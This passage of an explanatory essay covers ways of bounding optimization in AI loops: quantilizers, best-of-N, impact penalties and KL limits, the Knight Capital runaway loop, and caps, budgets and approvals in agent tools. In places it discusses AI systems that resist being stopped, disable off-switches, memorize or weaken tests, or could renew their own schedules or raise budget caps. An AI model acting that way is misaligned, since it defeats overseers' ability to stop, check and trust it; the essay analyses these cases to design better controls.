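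The lamp firm can illustrate his point. Suppose its manager always does the opposite of the advice. An agent that wanted a higher price would recommend lowering it, but the honest oracle keeps recommending a rise, so the price falls.

But the distinction is easy to lose. If the managers' software sends the oracle the question "Which answer, if we show it to this manager, will lead to the most profit?", the correct reply is "Lower the price". The oracle's answer is still true, but the software now selects what the manager reads for its effect on him. LawZero's predictor must be able to answer such questions, because the guardrail depends on the answers.

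Raymond D is right that feedback isn't always necessary. If the lamp firm asked once for the best price and set it, it would reach $30 in a single step. But it would stay at $30 when its costs rose, so it couldn't recover from a disturbance. MacDermott thought a loop with feedback could produce dangerous agency as easily as training on long-run results could, and that an oracle that wrote a single plan was much less worrying. Another participant was less sure that a single plan would be safer.

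The recent history of coding agents supports Raymond D's view of what people are likely to do. Within about a year, loops that programmers had written for themselves became standard features of commercial products. The programmers and companies built these loops on purpose, so this is evidence more about incentives than about accidents. A commenter in the thread also argued that if training that avoids agency makes models less capable for the same computing power, developers who need a certain level of ability will use more computing power, which could bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be.

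### Trained for results or asked for them

Two firms could achieve the same profits with very different systems. One trains an AI on its profits over several years and lets it run the business. The other asks an honest predictor every morning. *AI Safety* (2026) puts the second arrangement in terms of a software patch: a scaffold receives the goal and proposes installing the patch, and the predictor forecasts the consequences, but bringing them about does nothing for its training objective. The two systems would behave differently if the managers changed their minds:

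| Situation | AI trained on long-run profit | Honest predictor in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| The managers ask about something else | Its answers may still favour profit | Its answers have no reason to favour profit |
| They plan to do the opposite of the advice | It may give different advice to get the same result | It gives the same advice, and profit falls |
| They stop asking | It may resist, if it is capable enough | The optimization stops |

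The right-hand column assumes that training produced an honest predictor. Raymond D doubts that anyone could confirm this for a superhuman system, because several world models might fit the same data but give different answers about everything the data leave open. The column also assumes that the managers are free to stop. A firm whose competitors all consult oracles may find that stopping would put it at too great a disadvantage, even though nothing in the software prevents it.

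Retraining can turn the second system into the first. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations, including the effects of earlier answers, to enter the data for a new training run as ordinary facts, but they forbid using those effects to decide which predictor to keep. A firm that kept whichever version of its oracle had earned the most would break this rule, much like the company that kept its best-earning agents each month. After enough rounds, the firm's oracle could favour profit in its answer to any question.

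## Limits on how hard each step optimizes

The lamp firm's oracle always named the most profitable option. Another kind of restriction lets a system look for good options but limits how strongly it favours the best ones, because a flawed score is most likely to mislead at the extremes, where the top action may be one that no person would have considered. This kind of limit has a precise guarantee for a single choice, so we can calculate how much of that guarantee remains after many choices.

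### Picking at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 1 it copies the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

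Suppose an AI has to reduce deaths from cancer, and one method is to make patients die of something else first. If people would choose that method once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most once in 100,000 times, however well the method scores.

The general guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a. The quantilizer discards the worst actions and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so its own probability P(a) is at most p(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

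sum of P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of p(a) × c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee must hold even when only one action is harmful, so no action may be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The best rule within that limit raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions by the full factor of 1/q.

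The guarantee depends on how good the trusted distribution is. If ordinary actions have large risks that are normally offset by equally large benefits, a quantilizer could multiply the risks by ten without multiplying the benefits. MIRI mentions this weakness and also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

### From one choice to six

Repetition does little to weaken a quantilizer's guarantee if the harm from each step simply adds up. Let c be the expected harm of one step drawn from the trusted distribution. Each quantilized step has an expected harm of at most c/q, so the total over n steps is at most nc/q. With q = 0.1 and six steps, the limit is 60c. Six steps from the trusted distribution would have an expected harm of 6c, so the quantilizer is still at most ten times worse.

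This calculation also assumes that earlier steps don't change how harmful a trusted action is. A quantilizer that drives a car slightly faster each minute would break that assumption, because an ordinary turn of the wheel is far more dangerous at high speed.

Harm that needs a particular sequence is much worse. Suppose a disaster requires six specific actions in a row, and the trusted distribution would take each with a probability of 3.2%. The whole sequence then has a probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each action ten times likelier, or 32%, and the probability of all six becomes

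(1/0.1)^6 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000

A quantilizer that picks from the best fraction q of actions at each of n steps can raise the disaster's probability by a factor of up to (1/q)^n. If it instead ranked whole six-step sequences and picked one from the best tenth, the probability could rise at most tenfold, to one in a hundred million.

The factor of a million is a worst case that arises only if every action in the sequence ranks in the best tenth at its step. If each step's score concerned only that step, this would be a coincidence, and Taylor thought that quantilizing separate decisions was usually not dangerous. But many scores include an action's later consequences. A planner with a terminal value ranks an action highly because of where it leads, so every step towards a profitable long hack could rank near the top.

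Taylor illustrated the gap in the reasoning with a program that buys or sells one share every minute. The trusted distribution is a fair coin, so the program can't make either choice more than twice as likely as the coin would. Another computer records the choices as 0s and 1s and, after a million of them, runs the record as code. The trading program could encode a dangerous AI in its choices and stay within the twofold limit every minute. An ordinary quantilizer has no reason to do this, but the per-step limit alone wouldn't prevent it.

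Mild selection at each step can add up to strong optimization, as the string of 100 bits shows. Suppose the trusted distribution flips one bit at random, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the 100 possible flips by the resulting score and picks from the best ten. While at least ten bits are wrong, every flip it picks corrects one, so 90 bits are right after 90 runs. Once fewer than ten are wrong, some of the best ten flips make a right bit wrong. The number of wrong bits then changes as in an Ehrenfest urn with ten balls, and the string hovers around 95 right bits. It first reaches the target after about 1,277 runs on average, compared with 10^30 for the walk without selection. A quantilizer that chose once among whole sequences of 1,000 flips, also with q = 0.1, would finish with about 59 right bits.

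### Best-of-N sampling

Software often improves a language model's answers by sampling N of them and keeping the one with the highest score. This resembles a quantilizer because it limits how much selection can favor any answer. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its probability of appearing in a single sample. The formulas in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also give this bound, as a limiting case.

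Researchers usually report an average instead of this ceiling. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, takes the logarithm of how much likelier selection made each answer and averages it over the answers that selection produces. To calculate it, give each sample a rank u between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best. The winning rank has density N × u^(N−1), and the average of ln u for the winner is −1/N. The divergence is therefore

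ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 10 this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Since e^1.40 is about 4, a typical winning answer is about four times more likely than it was before selection.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper limit. For a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples, as with long texts.

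Beirami and colleagues also studied a version that writes a text one block at a time, picking the best of N candidates for each block. The limit grows in proportion to the number of blocks. After 50 blocks with N = 10, the software has drawn 500 samples and the limit is 50 × 1.40, or about 70 nats. A single best-of-N choice would need nearly 10^31 samples to reach the same limit.

Divergence measures how far selection has moved the outputs, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean harm. Fifty rounds of selection for politeness could reach 70 nats and only make the text very polite. A low figure isn't necessarily reassuring either, because divergence is an average. A system limited only by a cap of 1.40 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to about 8%. Best-of-ten sampling can't do that in one round, because it can make any action at most ten times as likely.

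Another common loop samples new answers until one passes a test. Beirami and colleagues show that its output follows the original distribution restricted to the answers that pass. The loop is therefore a quantilizer whose q is the pass rate, which nobody chose, and its divergence from the original distribution is ln(1/q). A harder test lowers q and weakens the guarantee. Suppose a coding agent writes a genuine solution once in 10,000 attempts and a program that memorizes the tests once in 1,000. If nothing else passes, the loop returns the memorizing program ten times out of eleven, even though it carries no state between attempts and each attempt is as harmless as it would be outside the loop.

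### Penalties that start afresh at every step

Quantilizers and best-of-N sampling limit how much likelier an action can become. An impact penalty looks at what the action does to the world. In the form described by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

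where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. Everything depends on the baseline, and each obvious choice gives the agent a bad incentive:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world at the start | The agent takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt, because a customer who eats it changes the world |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts it back, because the vase would have broken without it |
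| The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent can put a vase on the belt without a penalty, because the vase breaks later |

The last of these, the stepwise baseline, penalizes each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its good work. But the baseline also includes the effects of everything the agent has already set in motion. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent skipped its latest action, so there is no difference to penalize.

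Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts. After each action, the software predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, and compares that with what would happen if it had skipped the action too. The vase breaks only if the agent puts it on the belt, so the agent is penalized when it does. An earlier method compared the two futures at a single later moment and could miss anything that happened after it. Krakovna and colleagues' method adds up the differences over all later moments, giving less weight to distant ones.

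Delayed effects also arise outside the vase example. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) tested penalties in five small grid worlds, one of which let the agent disable its off-switch. The full method, which used rollouts, passed all five tests. A version without rollouts left the off-switch alone only when the penalty was heavy.

One way to measure impact is by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a list of other goals, so gaining power counts even if nothing breaks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) sets out a version that divides this change by the agent's current ability, since the numbers have no natural unit. This creates a loophole for small steps. Suppose the agent's total ability is 1 and it could raise this to 1,000. Doing so at once gives a penalty of (1,000 − 1)/1 = 999. Raising it by 10%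 at a time gives a penalty of only 0.1 per step, and 73 steps are enough, so the total penalty is 7.3. A rule that only rejected single steps with a penalty above 0.1 would allow all 73. Dividing by the starting ability throughout would close the loophole, since the penalties for the small steps would then add up to at least 999.

Rollouts can also miss harm that takes several actions, because they assume that the agent stops acting. If harm takes six actions and the first five do nothing by themselves, the first five rollouts look harmless. Measuring the agent's ability helps, since each action brings it closer to being able to do harm, but only if the list of goals includes one that reflects the change. *Towards a New Impact Measure* quotes a demanding standard for such measures, that no clever strategy should be able to evade them, and a method tested on five grid worlds is far from meeting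 it.

The weight of the penalty is also hard to set in advance. Overman and Bayati adjust it as the agent works, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones, so that the average loss over a long run stays near a chosen target.

### Counting visits over the whole run

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, applied the quantilizer's limit to a whole course of behaviour. Her setting is a world with a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them. Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy, a rule for choosing actions, spends in state s, with later moments counting for less. Her quantilal policy maximizes

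average reward − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states)

where Z₀ is the same share for the trusted policy and η sets how cautious the agent is. The ratio does the work of 1/q, but for visits over the run instead of single choices. If the trusted policy spends a billionth of its time in a dangerous state and the largest ratio is 10, the agent spends at most a hundred-millionth of its time there, whether getting there takes one step or six.

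Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that a computer can find such a policy exactly in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But her method assumes that harm depends on individual states and adds up over time. If harm depends on a sequence of actions, the state has to include a record of the sequence. With ten choices per step, there are a million possible records after six steps and 10^20 after twenty, so an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states can still be impractical.

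Experiments support limiting changes in the states a policy visits rather than in its actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared the two kinds of limit in five environments where agents tend to exploit a flawed reward. In a simulation of a patient's blood glucose, policies with similar action probabilities at each step led to very different glucose levels. Limiting how far the distribution of visited states could move from a trusted policy's prevented this directly, and did consistently better than limiting actions across the five environments. The two limits are equivalent only when later rewards don't count.

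A simpler approach is to quantilize only once, when choosing a final state. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, goes there and stays. If 100 states look good, but five only look good because the reward signal is faulty, the agent settles in one of those five 5% of the time. A maximizer might go straight to one of them. But the agent has to visit every state first, which is unacceptable if some are disastrous.

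### When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning while penalizing KL divergence from an earlier model that learned to imitate human text. The penalty is meant to keep the model from doing anything the imitated people wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a limit on the total KL divergence over the model's whole lifetime may fail to ensure this.

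Their argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of how people behave and, like the Scientist AI, halves a theory's weight for each extra bit. One such theory holds that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, and from then on do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. This theory fits the data exactly as well as the normal one, because the event isn't in the data. If it is 30 bits longer, its weight is about a billionth of the normal theory's. An agent can wait for the event and then start maximizing, at a cost of about

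30 × ln 2 = 20.8 nats

The agent incurs this penalty only once. Its own behaviour then seems to confirm the strange theory, and every further step fits that theory, so a million more steps add almost nothing to the penalty.

More training data barely helps. It rules out events that have now happened, but there is always a fairly simple event that hasn't. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly as the data grows.

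One experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral also played the student and served as the trusted policy. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a fixed limit on the agent's total divergence from the trusted policy. When the limit was 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, so each earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the agent's first few replies, and staying silent after that added almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. A judge model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

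Lengthening the conversation without changing the budget lowered the divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Lifetime divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so the average can be low even when a model switches to misbehaviour in one high-divergence step and then continues it for a long time with little further divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total.

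The experiment is an imperfect test of the theory. The proof requires a strategy that is simple because it maximizes reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because its agent had learned too little. Mixtral is also far from an ideal imitator. Still, the result fits the central claim that an imitator leaves room for simple behaviour people wouldn't show. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and it is hard to believe that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence.

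The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every theory of human behavior that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that the action has under any of them. Suppose people would brake 90% of the time and swerve 10% under one theory, but brake 60% and swerve 40% under another. The imitator brakes 60% of the time, swerves 10%, and asks a person for help the remaining 30%. If the true theory is among those it keeps, a system that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the people themselves. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator asks for help instead of leaving the system free to depart from human behavior. It asks less and less as it learns.

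Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Someone also has to be available to answer. An unattended loop would have to stop and wait, which is safe but defeats the purpose of many loops.

### The price of a limit on the whole run

If the selection allowed at each step compounds, a designer could limit the total instead, but a fixed total leaves very little for each step of a long run.

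Suppose each step's score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the trusted distribution, so that it averages 0.5. The next table compares three quantilizers. The first uses q = 0.1 at every step. The second also chooses separately at each step, but with a larger q, so that no whole sequence becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The third chooses once from the best tenth of whole sequences, which gives the same tenfold limit.

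| Steps in the run | q = 0.1 at every step | Separate choices, tenfold limit in total | One choice among whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first quantilizer keeps its high average but can make a 50-step sequence 10^50 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The other two are barely better than the trusted distribution after 1,000 steps. The loss is smaller when only a few decisions matter. If one step in the thousand determines the result, a quantilizer that chooses among whole sequences can apply its entire allowed increase in probability to that step.

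Computing that choice takes a lot of work. Picking the best of ten at each of six steps takes 60 samples, while sampling whole sequences until every step in one is among the best tenth takes a million attempts on average. The stepwise search needs far fewer samples because it keeps each good step and builds on it, which also lets small departures from the trusted distribution multiply. In most real tasks the world also responds to each action, so software that chooses whole sequences would have to predict those responses for every sequence, or choose among complete policies.

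Dividing the limit evenly among steps requires knowing the number of steps in advance, as with the risk budget for an oracle's answers. To keep the worst-case factor to 10 over 50 steps, each step may use q = 0.955. If the runner makes 100 calls instead, the factor is 100, and after 500 calls it is 10 billion. Kosoy's method avoids a fixed length by giving later moments less weight, but distant harm then hardly counts. With a discount of 1% per step, harm 1,000 steps from now has 0.004% of its full weight.

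Shrinking the allowance at each step would also work for a run of any length. The first step could use half of the total nats, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the sum never exceeds the limit. But if the total limit is a factor of ten, q reaches 0.998 by the tenth step, so there is almost no selection.

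## A trading program without its stop, and limits placed on the loop

A limit on a whole run is useless if the loop never checks it. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its programs lacked a stop and kept trading for about 45 minutes after it had filled its customers' orders. The program was repeating without optimizing, since it had no score and wasn't searching for anything better.

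### How the program lost its stop

The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and sent smaller "child" orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues. An old routine in the router, Power Peg, repeatedly sent child orders, counted the shares traded, and stopped when the count reached the size of the parent order. To buy 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. The child order was the bounded part of this loop, the count was the carried state, and the comparison with the parent order was the stopping rule.

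The stop disappeared years before anyone noticed:

- **2003:** Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- **2005:** Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg, which no longer stopped when a parent order was complete.
- **July 2012:** Knight installed code for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. This code reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, so on that server the flag still started Power Peg.
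- **1 August 2012:** Orders carrying the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly, and the eighth sent child orders without end.

Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. Staff tried to fix the fault while the market was open. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and Power Peg then started on those as well.

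The SEC's figures are easier to grasp as averages:

| Total | Average |
|---|---|
| 212 parent orders | |
| Over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes | 19,000 per parent order, or 1,500 a second |
| Over 397 million shares | 100 per trade |
| $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short | $2.5 million a second |
| Over $460 million lost | $170,000 a second |

A trade of 100 shares is ordinary, so a check on the size of each order would probably have let nearly all of Knight's orders through. But together, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of all trading in 75 stocks and contributed to price changes of over 5%. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, and prices moved by over 10%.

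The router did not favour profitable trades or learn from losing ones, so it behaved more like the digital clock than like AlphaEvolve. Even without an aim, it built up a position of $6.65 billion.

### A limit at the gateway

An American regulation already required a stop that would have limited the loss. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires controls that prevent orders exceeding pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate", for each customer and for the broker itself. The broker must also block duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size, whether the problem appears in a single order or over a short period.

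With limited exceptions, the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. This matters when customers run their own trading software through a broker's connection, because the software can't raise the threshold no matter how many orders it generates.

Knight had several checks, but most of them examined orders before they reached the router, when the 212 parent orders still looked normal. The router turned one order into thousands, and no control compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. The SEC therefore faulted Knight for having no adequate control immediately before orders went to the market.

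One check did reach the child orders. It kept each order's price within 9.5% of the best price on the market, but it was applied to each order separately, and it exempted orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction. All 212 parent orders arrived before the open.

Knight also had a limit on a running total, but nothing happened when the total exceeded it. Trades that the system couldn't match to an unfilled order went into a holding account with a limit of $2 million. At the average rate above, the position would have passed that limit in less than a second. The account wasn't linked to the controls on sending orders, so the router kept sending them.

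The firm relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff noticed the account growing when the market opened, but the monitoring program gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. A one-minute delay in reacting would have let through about 89,000 more trades and lost an average of $10 million.

Some trading groups had position limits that ignored orders still waiting to trade. Such a limit always lags behind a fast loop. If confirmations took two seconds to arrive, for example, Knight would have had about $5 million of orders in the market that the limit did not yet count.

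A working firm-wide threshold would have limited the loss but not prevented the fault. If the router had stopped at a total position of $100 million, it would have traded for about 40 seconds and, at the same rate of loss, lost Knight around $7 million. Knight had survived a loss of about that size the previous October, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote live prices. It responded by adding controls to that desk's system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

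The firm had other chances to prevent the disaster. From 8:01 that morning, the system sent staff 97 automated e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC also thought a second technician checking the installation could have found the missed server. A cumulative limit works whatever the fault is, while these precautions depend on someone anticipating it or noticing it in time.

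Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Such limits still need upkeep. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, warns firms that temporarily raise a threshold to make sure it returns to its old value. It also warns about firms that let a trading venue set their thresholds.

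### What limits an AI loop in 2026

Developers now have a range of limits for AI loops, and these differ in which part of the loop they restrict and who can change them:

| Limit | What it restricts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on rounds, counted by a program | Number of times the runner calls the model | Anyone who can edit the program |
| Turn limit written into a goal | Number of turns, as judged by a model | The user, though the model interprets it |
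| Cap on spending, tokens or time | Fuel for one session | Anyone who can edit the configuration |
| Expiring schedule | How long the runner keeps starting new runs | The user, or an agent with scheduling tools |
| Wiped memory | Carried state in the model's context | Anyone who can add to the next run's input |
| Protected tests | Changes to the selection signal | Anyone who can write to the test files |
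| Human approval | Which results take effect | Anyone who controls permissions on the code |

### Caps on rounds

The software company Vercel documents two ways to build an agent loop, and only one limits the number of steps by default. A loop built with the component in *ToolLoopAgent* stops after 20 steps unless the developer chooses another rule. The hand-written loop in *Manual Agent Loop* ends only when the model stops requesting tools, though the page later shows how to add a maximum number of iterations.

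Zarar (2026), in *Replacing prompts with loops*, describes a loop with firm caps that repairs flaky tests, which sometimes fail and then pass when rerun. A script runs the whole test suite. If a test fails, Claude receives a short summary of the failure and edits the code, and then OpenAI's Codex reviews the patch. The two models have at most five rounds of review, and the script ends the loop after 20 full test runs or three clean runs in a row.

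The script does all the counting, and Claude is not allowed to edit it. An agent wrote the script at Zarar's request, but the agent that repairs the tests can't add a sixth round. If the five-round cap applies to each repair, 20 test runs allow at most 100 reviews, so the caps multiply but the maximum is still known in advance.

These caps limit how long the loop runs but give little indication of whether it has succeeded. A flaky test that fails one time in ten will pass three times in a row 73% of the time, so the loop can finish well within its caps with the fault still there.

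A turn limit in Claude Code's goal command is less reliable than a counter in a script, because it depends on models to track the turns. According to Anthropic, the user writes the limit into the goal as text, such as "or stop after 20 turns". Claude reports its progress against this clause, and the evaluator model judges from the conversation alone whether the loop should end. A miscount by either model could therefore extend the run.

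Resuming an interrupted session restores the goal but resets the turn count, timer and spending total to zero. Regardless of the wording, the command pauses if Claude goes several turns without using a tool and clears the goal if the account runs out of credit. For a user with a prepaid balance, that balance may be the only firm limit on total spending.

### Caps on spending

Docker's *Budget* documents a stricter mechanism in a tool for running teams of agents. No caps apply by default, but the user can cap a session's cost, its tokens or the time its agents spend working. When the session reaches a cap, it stops without a prompt to continue, and the user can raise the cap only by editing the configuration file.

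All the agents in a session share one budget. Docker's reason is that if each agent had its own, one with a budget of 50 cents could start ten helpers and spend another $5. Similarly, each of the 32 chained kernel programs could use up a full timer.

The budget can still fall short of a firm limit in several ways:

- The software checks it only between turns, so the last turn can overshoot. Docker's own example stops after spending $0.0312 of a $0.0300 budget.
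- A model with no listed price counts as free, although the software displays a warning.
- The counters are held in memory, so restarting the server sets them to zero even if the old conversation continues.
- Each new session gets a new budget.

The last of these matters most for loops that restart the agent. Carlini's compiler cost about $10 per session on average and nearly $20,000 in total. A $50 cap on each session might never have stopped one, and 2,000 sessions could have cost up to $100,000 without exceeding it. An outer loop needs its own budget, stored where it survives restarts. An agent that can run shell commands, as in one of Docker's examples, must also have no access to the configuration file, or it could raise the cap for the next session.

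Claude Code also has a spending cap, but it applies only when Claude Code runs non-interactively, as it does in scripts, according to the documentation quoted in LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short*.

### Schedules that expire

Claude Code can also run a prompt at regular intervals, for example to check whether a test has finished. Anthropic makes these recurring tasks expire after seven days, which "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". This is a sensible default for that purpose, since most people who have forgotten a loop won't renew it.

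The seven-day expiry still allows many runs. A task that runs every minute, the shortest interval available, could run 10,080 times before it expires, and one session can hold 50 tasks. The expiry also doesn't limit what each run costs or does.

These tasks are also easy to renew. The documentation advises users who need more time to cancel the task and recreate it, or to use a more durable scheduler that works outside the session. Claude has the tools to create and delete these tasks, so an agent that considered its work unfinished could in principle schedule another week. An administrator can prevent this by setting a variable that turns the scheduler off, provided the agent can't change the variable.

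Leaving a session does not always stop its loop. When a user detaches from a background session by pressing Ctrl+C twice, a waiting loop keeps running unless the user pressed Esc first.

### Memory that comes back by another route

Many loops start each agent with an empty context. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a set-up that goes further. Five times a day, a small computer starts a Claude session that looks through eight code repositories for work and gives each task to a separate agent, along with a short brief and a new copy of the code. When the agent finishes, another instance of Claude reviews its changes without seeing its reasoning.

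This makes each task independent of the last agent's train of thought, but much information carries over. The session in charge writes a note whenever something breaks in an interesting way, and after five months there were 98 notes, some correcting earlier ones. The repositories, the list of open issues and a file of questions for Holloran are also kept.

The loop can also create its own work. After dealing with urgent problems and existing issues, it looks through suggestions left by earlier agents and turns them into new issues, so a later run can act on an idea without any agent having to remember it. Wiping the context limits how far one mistaken line of reasoning can spread, but the loop as a whole can still pursue a project for months.

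Its review stage has no stated cap on rounds. An agent keeps revising its changes until the reviewer replies "No issues found", so a reviewer that always found another small fault could keep the agent revising indefinitely. The script checks usage meters before it starts a session, but that check can't limit usage during the session.

### Tests the agent may not change

Zarar's agent may edit the tests, since some flaky tests are themselves faulty. The agent can therefore change the selection signal used to judge it, and the safeguard is the second model. In one case, Claude had put a test's checks where the program silently caught any errors, so a failed check might not have failed the test. Codex noticed this, and Claude moved the checks. We can't tell from one example how often a reviewer would miss such a problem, but a script counting passes would never detect this kind of mistake.

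A user of the goal command can write "no other test file is modified" into the goal. Like the turn limit, this is a request, and a model judges from the conversation whether it was met. If Claude ran a script that altered a test file and the conversation didn't mention it, the judging model couldn't detect the change. Removing write access to the file is much more reliable. Even then, an agent can memorize the answers, as Codex did with its lookup table.

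### Approval before the results take effect

Holloran's agents work under a separate account that can propose changes but can't approve them or merge them into the main code. The code-hosting service enforces these limits, so they hold even if an agent misreads an instruction. Approval also acts as a selection signal, because the next run builds on whatever Holloran has merged.

The weak point is his attention. In November, a single run proposed 36 changes, and he merged 33 of them within a few hours. If that means three hours, he had less than six minutes for each, even if he did nothing else. Many may have been routine updates that needed no more time than that, and his review comes only after every automated check has passed. He also starts by reading a list of the reviewer's findings that the agent chose to skip. But adding agents can increase the number of proposals without giving him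 more hours to review them.

Approval also cannot prevent effects that occur before it. Holloran mentions two problems that did not depend on him merging anything: the set-up used a month's allowance of automated testing in 11 days after he made the repositories private, and access tokens leaked into session transcripts.

Knight's staff were in a much worse position because they could see trades only after they had happened. Human approval works for a loop whose results can wait a few hours, but only an automatic limit is fast enough for one that acts 1,500 times a second.

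### Who is responsible under EU law

The market access rule specifies which firm is responsible and what kind of limit it must have. The European Union's AI Act is much broader and less specific. It has no separate category for agents and doesn't set a maximum number of rounds or a budget for them.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act regulates two things when an agent is built on another company's model. The first is the general-purpose model, such as Claude or Gemini, whose provider has duties under one chapter of the Act. The second is the AI system, which includes the software that calls the model and gives it tools. The system's provider and the organization that uses the system each have their own duties. The model provider, the system provider and the organization using the system may be three different companies.

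The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that both sets of rules apply to agents, though it calls its thinking on the subject preliminary. The rules take effect at different times:

| Applies from | Rules | Object |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | System |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Model |
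| August 2026 | Transparency towards people who deal with an AI or see its output | System |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | System |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | System |

The last two dates are later than in the original Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. As of December 2026, the duties for the model already apply, but the most demanding duties for the system around it are still a year away.

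The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is for model providers. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", and providers have to consider, among other things, these models' autonomy and use in agents. They must therefore think about loops that other people might build, but they can't see every loop or set its stopping rule. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, points out that a model provider's compliance doesn't cover another company's agent.

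A provider's duties under the Act depend on how the system is used. The same model in the same kind of loop would be high-risk if it ranked job applicants, but normally not if it repaired tests, so programmers like Zarar and Holloran are unlikely to face the high-risk rules even after 2027. For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, records and human oversight, and a provider could use caps or approvals to meet these requirements. Nannini and colleagues also argue that the limits on what an agent may do should sit outside the model. By that standard, a counter in a script is a better limit than a sentence in a prompt.

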